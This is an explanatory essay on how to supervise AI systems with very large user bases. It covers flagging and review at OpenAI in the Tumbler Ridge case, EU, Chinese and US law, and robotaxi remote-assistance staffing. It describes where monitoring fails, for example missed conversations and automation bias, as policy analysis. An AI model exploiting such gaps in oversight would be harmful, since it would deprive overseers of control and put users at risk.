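# Human oversight requirements for AI systems with very large user bases

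## What it means to supervise an AI system with millions of users

Human oversight, or supervision, of an AI system means that people watch the system while it runs and have the ability and authority to intervene. The practice is older than AI. Pilots watch autopilots and control-room staff watch reactors, and researchers have studied for decades how well they do it. In those settings a few people watch one machine, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users writes more than any staff could read. Regulators who still want people to supervise such a system have to decide how much supervision to require, from which company, and at what cost.

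### A conversation about violence

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, about a plan to shoot people. OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with violence, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what can happen next. Automated tools, including text classifiers, blocklists and other AI models, scan conversations for signs of trouble. If a tool flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and the account's history. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account or send the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Users and outsiders can also report content, as OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes, but private chats rarely have witnesses, so a person will usually see a conversation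 only if software flags it first.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and the account came up for review. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account, but the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found her second account only after she was identified as the shooter, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

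The details of the staff debate come from the Wall Street Journal, which relied at least partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. By late October 2026 OpenAI had gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents on the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company has also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chats secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The basic facts are firmer, since OpenAI has acknowledged the second account and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. Supervision fell short in a different way on each account. The shooter's first account was detected, and staff read the conversations but disagreed about what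 to do. Nobody at OpenAI linked the second account to a user the company had already banned until it was too late to matter.

### Who supervises, and when

The *provider* of an AI system is the company that develops it and places it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its use. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes these roles from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and finds them useful outside the law as well. A hospital that buys a tool for reading scans is a deployer, and the toolmaker is the provider. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, so it can retrain the model and read the chats. A *reviewer* is a person who examines individual outputs, conversations or decisions for the deployer.

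People can supervise an AI system at different moments, and the timing largely determines what they can prevent. Under *prior approval*, which engineers call "human in the loop", a person must agree before each output or action takes effect, as when a car asks its driver to confirm every lane change. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate through which everything must pass. Prior approval can stop a mistake before it does damage, but only if the person recognises the mistake and rejects it. It also limits the system to the speed of its approvers. A chatbot under prior approval would hold each reply until an employee had read it, which would make it too slow for conversation.

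*Live monitoring*, or "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while people watch and can step in. For example, a car might choose its own route but let the driver overrule it. Baum and Laux compare the person in this role to a switch, which can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. Live monitoring can prevent harm that unfolds slowly enough for someone to notice and respond. It doesn't work for emergency braking, their example of the limit, because the braking is over before a driver could intervene.

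*Aggregate oversight* relies on statistics, samples and audits instead of case-by-case review. For example, a carmaker might review the braking records of a whole fleet and reset the sensitivity of the brakes, which can improve only future braking. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal intent. Press.lv's *OpenAI раскрыла долю пользователей с признаками психоза и суицидальных мыслей* reports these figures and adds that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and doctors worked on how the model should respond. A company can use such an estimate to establish that a problem is large (0.15% of every hundred million users is 150,000 people) and to justify changing the model, but not to identify which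 users need immediate help.

The review of Van Rootselaar's first account does not fit neatly into these forms. It began with *flagging*, the automated selection of cases for a person to review. The review came too late to stop ChatGPT's replies, which had already gone out, but eight months early as a check on what the user might do next. Baum and Laux note that, in general, the label depends on which process is meant. This matters for regulation because "a human reviews it" can describe control over an answer, over an account, or only over the next version of the software.

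### What an overseer needs

A person assigned to oversee an AI system may still be unable to do it effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A high volume of use strains each of these conditions in a different way. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much is enough in a given setting, which is the main question for a regulator.

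Overseers must be able to change an outcome as well as see it. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may need only the freedom to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object in an office where nobody considers objections. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a similar problem in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, job-centre advisers there had the authority to overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Heavy workloads, thin training and managers who discouraged or forbade overrides left them little practical chance to do so. At OpenAI, the investigators could not make the most serious decisions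 themselves. They pushed to contact the police far more often than the usual rate at the time, about 15 to 30 times a year, but met resistance from the legal team, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal story.

An overseer must know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy, but does not need perfect access to the facts. Sterz and colleagues count the preselection of outputs, such as by flagging, among the aids to oversight, because a person with fewer cases can examine each one properly. However, reviewers then see only what the software flags. Any dangerous conversation it passes over adds to the *miss rate*, the share of serious cases that supervision fails to catch. Setting the software to flag more freely raises the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, and leaves reviewers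 less time for each case. Social media companies already face this pressure, and the EDPS describes moderators who must judge a flagged post within seconds. That may be long enough to judge a photograph, but not to recognise the kind of risk that, by OpenAI's own account, appears only in the pattern of a long conversation or across several.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Their example of its absence is a job watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing flagged chats can be similarly dull when nearly all of them are harmless, and draining when they are not. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an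 AI system, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the answers one at a time, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. The study had only four workshops of three people each, so it is better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors reviewers miss. A mostly reliable system can also lead reviewers into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

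The last condition, fitting intentions, requires overseers to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. High volume tends to weaken this condition through targets. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 for recovering welfare overpayments, staff had a formal duty to check automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many staff approved notices without proper review because management's policies and targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

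The intentions at OpenAI are harder to judge. Its lawyers argued for users' privacy, and the company said that police can cause distress by arriving unannounced at a young person's home. An overseer ought to weigh both concerns. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more serious allegation, that the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies it. If the allegation held up, it would mean that management had the unfitting intentions, and better reviewers would not have helped.

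Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by conditions that a single person must meet, but large companies tend to divide those conditions among several people. The employees who read Van Rootselaar's chats and wanted to call the police had the facts and apparently the right intentions, but not the final say. Division of labour is unavoidable at this scale and can work well, but it can also leave a reviewer answerable for an outcome that someone else controls. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most critical danger of badly designed oversight, which creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means.

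### Handling cases and finding faults

The word "oversight" covers both handling individual cases and finding faults in the system, and these jobs need different people. Gaube and colleagues give examples from radiology. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer follows the tool's performance over many scans, notices that it is drifting and retrains it. The radiologist needs medical judgement and a little time with the report. The designer needs records from many patients and the power to change the software, and may never look closely at any one patient.

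An oversight team can be good at catching the misuse it looks for and still miss other harms. When large numbers of ChatGPT users began having disturbing conversations, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see the scale of what was happening, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

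Some faults never produce a case for a reviewer to examine. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT with more than a dozen made-up accounts, and found that it often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A reviewer who waits for flagged cases is unlikely to discover a missing alert, because it never enters the queue. Usage statistics can miss it too. OpenAI published figures the same month showing that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but these don't measure whether the alerts work. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI disputes the test and says that much of it may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replies that some of its accounts had been linked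 for long enough and that none produced a timely alert.

If a law requires "human oversight" without specifying the work involved, the company decides much of what that work will be. It could employ thousands of reviewers but never test its alerts, or run excellent audits but have nobody to read a threatening message.

### Three positions

Proposals for supervising very large systems fall roughly into three groups. Under the first, a company would add reviewers as its users or their conversations multiply. Supporters of the second put little trust in individual reviewers and ask for *institutional oversight*, in which the organisation must prove, before and during use, that its system and its supervision work. Under the third, automated monitors watch the system and people review the cases that the monitors flag. The proposals differ on how much supervision is worth paying for and how to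 tell when there is enough. They also differ on whether the duty to supervise should depend on the number of users or the severity of the harm a system could do, and on whether a regulator should fix a number of staff, fix a result that the supervision has to achieve, or demand evidence and judge each company on it.

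## What the law already requires and the limits on requiring more

Each of these proposals depends on a government's power to order a company to keep people supervising its AI system, and some governments have already used that power. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep human oversight of certain systems. Since July 2026, China has required companies that run companion chatbots to employ staff in proportion to their scale. Neither law requires the company behind a general chatbot to have people read its conversations. A government could probably impose a narrow duty, such as human review of flagged threats to life, but a duty to read private chats at large would be much harder to defend.

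### The EU's duty to oversee high-risk systems

The AI Act divides oversight duties between provider and deployer, and Article 14 covers the provider's design duties. Under the consolidated wording of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against automation bias, interpret the output, reverse it and stop the system safely. But the provider has to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider of software that only ranks applicants could arguably leave out the stop button.

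The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Competence and authority match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, knowledge and power. The article does not mention workload, which undermined oversight by the Polish job-centre advisers, though a court could read it into "support".

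Article 26 does not set a number of staff and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The oversight rules require a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

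Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone. Bauer seems right about Article 14 taken on its own. Article 26 goes further by requiring the deployer to appoint people, but one well-trained employee for ten million users might satisfy its wording. A regulator would have to argue that one person cannot "effectively" oversee a system of that size, and no court has yet had to decide this.

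No court will do so for some time, because lawmakers have postponed both articles. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July and delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were both late, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms the delay in standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

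The new dates do not depend on the remaining standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so companies should not count on another extension. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A company that replaces its chatbot's underlying model every few months would struggle to claim the exemption, but the seller of a hiring tool that doesn't change might keep it for years.

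### Why general chatbots mostly fall outside

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives a checklist with two ways a system can count as high-risk. Either it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice, but not conversation, companionship or advice to someone in distress. The test doesn't consider the number of users, so a CV-screening tool with fifty customers can be high-risk even if a chatbot with five hundred million users is not.

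Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes it. A provider can still avoid the classification by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials and building the chatbot to match. Elections are another listed area, but the draft leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing the vote, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

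The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in mid-November. If the Commission keeps this reading, a careless provider could have a wider duty than it expected. Article 14 addresses risks to health and safety from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it is foreseeable that people will discuss suicide and violence with chatbots. The duty to appoint overseers, however, would often fall on the deployer. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank applicants would be the deployer for that purpose, and its recruiters would do the overseeing.

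The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within the areas the list already covers. Adding ordinary conversation would therefore require new legislation.

Some lighter duties already apply to general chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that such labels reveal how content was made but not who is behind it. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A general image generator falls under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The lawmakers mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but let the provider choose. A provider could meet this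 duty with human reviewers or largely with software.

A voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models comes closer to a staffing duty. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to give appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models. This is a form of institutional oversight, and a signatory could comply fully without employing anyone to read chats.

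### Human review of single decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

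A chatbot's reply is not usually a decision about anyone in this sense, but closing a user's account can be, at least if the user's income depends on it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. The same year the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A chatbot company that let software score its users for dangerousness, and had reviewers confirm the scores, could face the same argument. Article 22 therefore bears on what a company does to a user after flagging them, but doesn't require the company to flag anyone.

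The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries, contains a firmer duty to employ people. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user can complain, and Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The staff's workload depends on the number of complaints, which is far smaller than the number of posts. Software can therefore make the initial decisions, even at very large scale, as long as people supervise the decisions on complaints. This is a useful precedent for requiring human oversight at scale, but it depends on someone complaining, which is unlikely when ChatGPT fails to report a user who is planning violence.

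Article 42(2) of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish the number of people they assign to content moderation in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support. They must also report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each language. The article sets no minimum number of moderators, so a platform with two for a language complies by reporting two, although the figure may embarrass the company or lead a regulator to check whether it meets its other duties.

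Both provisions apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a private chat does not do this. They don't cover search engines either, so a chatbot would not have to comply with them just because the Commission classed it as a very large search engine. That classification would require risk assessments, mitigation measures and independent audits. Under the Digital Omnibus, regulators are to start with those documents when they examine an AI system that forms part of a very large platform or search engine.

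Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids authorities to impose on intermediaries a general duty to monitor the information they carry or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still issue orders about specific content. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), decided under the same rule in an older law, the Court of Justice allowed an order that Facebook remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, partly because Facebook could search for them automatically without assessing each one itself. Whether Article 8 protects chatbot companies is unsettled. Users' stored messages look like hosted content, but the replies come from the company's own system. If it does, a national government could not order a company's staff to read all chats, and the EU could do so only by changing its own law.

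### China's rules for companion services

China has gone further than the EU in tying staffing requirements to scale, though for a narrower group of services. Its measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools. The measures therefore cover a virtual girlfriend but seem to exclude a general chatbot that people use mainly for work or facts. Many people use one chatbot for both companionship and work, and the exclusions don't clearly settle how to classify it.

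A company covered by the rules must have technical tools and personnel for managing content in proportion to the type, scale and user characteristics of its service. The rule sets no ratio of staff to users, so the authorities will have to judge what is proportionate. They will have a chance to do so when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, because the company must then carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator. The company must also do this when it launches a service or changes it significantly. The assessment has to cover the number of users, the time they spend on the service and their ages, as well as how the company identifies users in extreme situations and responds.

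In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft that would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The company would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' summary of the adopted version does not list human takeover. According to the summary, the company must produce calming content and encourage a user in extreme emotion to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, it must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

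The change greatly affects staffing. To take over conversations, a company would need trained people on call day and night, able to step in within minutes, and enough of them to handle the week's peak demand. An unspecified "intervention" could be an automated message, with an employee phoning the family afterwards. The draft would have been the clearest test anywhere of live monitoring for a mass-market chatbot. The government faced few legal obstacles to such a duty but, for whatever reason, appears to have chosen a weaker requirement.

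Where no other law sets a penalty, China's fines are modest, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even if someone is harmed. Chinese authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop providing the service, which a large company would fear more than the fine. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches the oversight duties will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

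### Testing a staffing order in the EU

Suppose the EU went further and required every chatbot company with over 50 million European users to employ one reviewer for every 100,000 of them. A company with 100 million European users would need 1,000 reviewers, who would read a random selection of chats. The company would challenge the law before the Court of Justice, arguing that the law restricts its freedom to conduct a business and its users' rights to privacy and data protection, all of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

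The Charter allows such restrictions if they are set out in legislation, leave the core of the right intact and are proportionate. A duty is proportionate if it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and imposes no greater burden than its benefit justifies. The aim here, saving lives, would not be in dispute. On complex economic and technical questions, the Court usually gives lawmakers wide latitude and strikes down only what is manifestly inappropriate. It gives them less latitude when a law seriously intrudes on privacy. In 2014, for example, it annulled the EU's directive on storing everyone's telephone and internet records.

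On suitability, the Court would ask whether the order helps to achieve its aim. If each reviewer works seven hours a day and spends five minutes on a conversation, 1,000 reviewers can read 84,000 conversations a day. If each of the 100 million users has one conversation a day, the reviewers will see fewer than one in a thousand. Reading such a small random sample can show how the chatbot generally behaves, but it will almost never identify a particular user in danger.

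The same staff could accomplish much more by reading flagged chats. By OpenAI's estimate, about 150,000 of the 100 million users would show signs of possible suicidal intent in a given week. The reviewers could read 420,000 conversations in a five-day week, enough for one from each of those people and 270,000 false alarms. This optimistically assumes that the software flags everyone it should. Still, an order to review flagged conversations would pass this step, while an order to read conversations at random would probably fail if its stated aim were to rescue individuals.

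Necessity would be the hardest step for a fixed ratio. The company would propose something less burdensome, such as better classifiers with 300 reviewers, and argue that it protects users equally well. If its flagging is accurate, it would have a strong case that the extra 700 people add little. The government could reply that simple rules are valuable because they are easy to understand and enforce. The Court accepted this kind of argument in 2009, when it upheld an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers and held that a state may pursue road safety through such rules. A ratio is also easy to enforce, but the Italian ban removed the danger it addressed, while a company can employ the required number of reviewers and still miss most of the dangerous chats.

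Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying what work must be done instead of how many people must do it. The European Parliament and Council defended the new ban on sexual deepfakes on the grounds that it is closely tailored and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. A duty to have enough competent people to review every flagged threat to life within a set time would follow the same pattern.

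The last step is to weigh the burden against the benefit. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011) the Court considered an order that a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court held that this failed to strike a fair balance between copyright and the provider's freedom to do business, and that it might also infringe the customers' rights. A chatbot company could not simply rely on that result, because protecting human life matters more than protecting music royalties. But an order to read chats at random would also expose every customer, have no end date and make the company pay the full cost, all of which would count against it. An order to review flagged threats would probably survive, because it would expose far fewer people to a human reader.

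### People reading private chats

Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because human review intrudes on users however much the company can afford to spend. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, often because no person is listening. A message about suicidal thoughts reveals health information, which the GDPR specially protects. An AI law would not override that protection, since the Digital Omnibus restates that EU privacy and data protection law continues to apply. Human review might even defeat its purpose if people in crisis, whom it is meant to protect, stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that nobody supervises, though how many would do so is uncertain.

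Relying on software alone also carries risks, because automated scanning reaches every user, while a human reader sees only a few, and a wrong flag can send police to someone's home. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the automated screening of airline passengers, the Court of Justice required a person to review each match individually before the authorities act against anyone. Privacy law therefore tends to oppose people browsing through chats but to favour having a person check the software's conclusion before anyone acts on it. A law could address both concerns by, for example, hiding the user's name until a reviewer confirms the danger and recording who opened each conversation.

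A duty to review past chats would conflict with the basic design of some services. Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in 2025, stores conversations in encrypted form so that the company cannot read them. Proton would have to redesign Lumo or withdraw it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that requiring a messaging service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for everybody. Lumo differs from a messaging service because its model has to process the text to answer. Software could check a message at that moment without anyone keeping a readable copy. A legislator who wants to preserve such services would need to accept automated checks for them, with human review only when a user agrees to it or asks for help.

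### Obstacles in the United States

American law requires less. States have begun to regulate companion chatbots, and since January 2026 California has required their operators to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Software can follow such a protocol by itself. A state that wanted to require human reviewers would face constitutional objections, and valid federal law might pre-empt, or override, the requirement if the two conflicted.

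Companies will argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of posts as expression. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, and the parties later settled. A duty to employ reviewers would be easier to defend than a duty to suppress particular replies, because it regulates how a company runs its business. A prior approval requirement would be the hardest to defend, because the state would be forbidding the company to publish an answer until someone had cleared it.

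Courts may block even a disclosure rule. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on contested subjects. A count of reviewers by language, like the one the DSA requires, is more factual and should fare better.

A law that compelled staff to read chats and pass threats to the police could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. A defendant could argue that the reviewers were acting for the government and had searched without a warrant. Current federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but expressly does not require them to search for it. Courts have generally let prosecutors use what companies find, reasoning that the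 companies search for their own purposes. The Supreme Court accepted an argument similar to the defendant's in 1989, when it held that the Constitution applied to drug tests that railway companies carried out under federal rules. It upheld the tests because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. A mandate to review flagged chats and offer help would be safer than a mandate to report users to the police because it would be closer to the railway case. The government would also have to contend with users' expectation of privacy in their chats, which courts have only begun to consider.

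Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, depends more on politics. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, displaces state laws that would hold an online service liable as the publisher of someone else's content. It may not protect chatbot companies, because their own systems compose the replies. The larger threat to state mandates is a general federal bar on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and supporters failed to get a similar measure into that year's defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws they considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself, but this one also asked for federal legislation to replace them. The proposed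 legislation would exclude child safety, so a state duty to supervise chatbots for minors has a better chance of surviving than one for all users.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, seems less likely to pre-empt state laws without setting a federal standard. A federal standard could require human supervision without facing the pre-emption problem, but the First and Fourth Amendments would limit it just as they limit the states.

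## The case for staffing that grows with use

The simplest human oversight rule a government could impose on an AI company is a minimum number of supervisors that rises with use. Legislators have debated such minimums in most detail for robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Stuck cars are easier to count than dangerous conversations, and the debate has produced specific figures, so robotaxis are a good test of the idea before it is applied to chatbots.

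### The argument for a minimum

If one trip in 10,000 leaves a car stuck in a junction, a service that provides 400,000 trips a week will have 40 stuck cars a week, and a service ten times larger will have 400. Better software lowers the rate, but the number of stuck cars falls only if the rate drops faster than use grows. Likewise, if a chatbot's audience doubles and the share of users in crisis stays the same, the number of users in crisis also doubles.

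Some incidents need a person to intervene. A driverless car may stop because its software cannot interpret the scene, and a firefighter who wants to get past has to reach somebody who can move it. In 2026, California state senator Dave Cortese introduced SB 1246, a bill on driverless cars. He argued that emergency crews cannot wait for understaffed remote operators, according to the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). In a press release, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, his office promised to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles "with no accountability".

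Supporters also think the company should pay. Conklin (2026) argues this on behalf of Cal Cities, an association of California cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The law at the time did not require companies to send anyone to the scene of a crash or a blocked road. Local emergency staff could be left to do the job, and the city would then pay for the firefighters' time while the company kept the fares.

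Competition could make this worse. Passengers can't see how many people supervise a robotaxi, so they are unlikely to pay extra for a well-staffed service. A company that keeps spare staff for rare emergencies pays for them every day, so a rival without them can charge less until an emergency happens. A legal minimum would require both companies to keep spare staff. Cortese made a similar point about California's autonomous vehicle rules when he asked for public safety to come before "corporate speed-to-market pressures" (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*).

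SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored the bill, and the Teamsters, firefighters and highway patrol officers supported it. The unions have jobs at stake as well as safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), SEIU argued that the new jobs robotaxi companies create should be in the United States because robotaxis replace American drivers. A ratio chosen partly to create jobs could easily be stricter than safety requires.

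The supporters' best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The city's traffic lights went dark, and driverless cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the cars off the streets. The union SEIU added that stopped cars had blocked fire engines and ambulances.

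The blackout also shows why average demand is a poor guide to staffing. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. But they all run the same software, so one unfamiliar condition can stop hundreds of them together. A chatbot company faces a similar risk if a new version of its model starts giving dangerous answers to everyone at once. Supporters of a minimum can reasonably argue that staff who look idle on most days are needed for emergencies like these.

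### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies already employ people to help their cars from a distance, and most call this *remote assistance*. Waymo described its version in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey. The letter is in a file of company replies that opens with one from Aurora, a driverless truck maker, cited as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

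When the software in a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a question to the company's operations centres, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system passes the question to an available agent certified for that kind of task. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around the obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. When advice arrives, the software checks it against the car's current surroundings and can reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request.

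More senior agents, all in the United States, deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Waymo does not let any agent drive a car in traffic. It has a tool for moving a stopped car a short distance off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a car, at up to 10 mph, after everything else has failed.

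Remote assistance therefore works more like flagging than live monitoring, since Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars for problems. It has the same weakness as flagging, because a car that misreads a scene with full confidence won't request help, and the agents may learn of the mistake only from a passenger, a police officer or a crash alert. Hiring more agents would shorten the wait for cars that request help but do little to catch these mistakes.

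### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because the fleet total includes cars that are charging, parked or under repair. The Assembly committee noted that it is unclear how many of the 3,000 operate at once. If half were on the road, each agent would serve about 21 cars. But fewer than 70 people could handle an emergency. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo reserves the most complex tasks for its American team. If the same split applies to those on duty, at most 35 people could take charge after a collision, or one for every 86 cars in the fleet.

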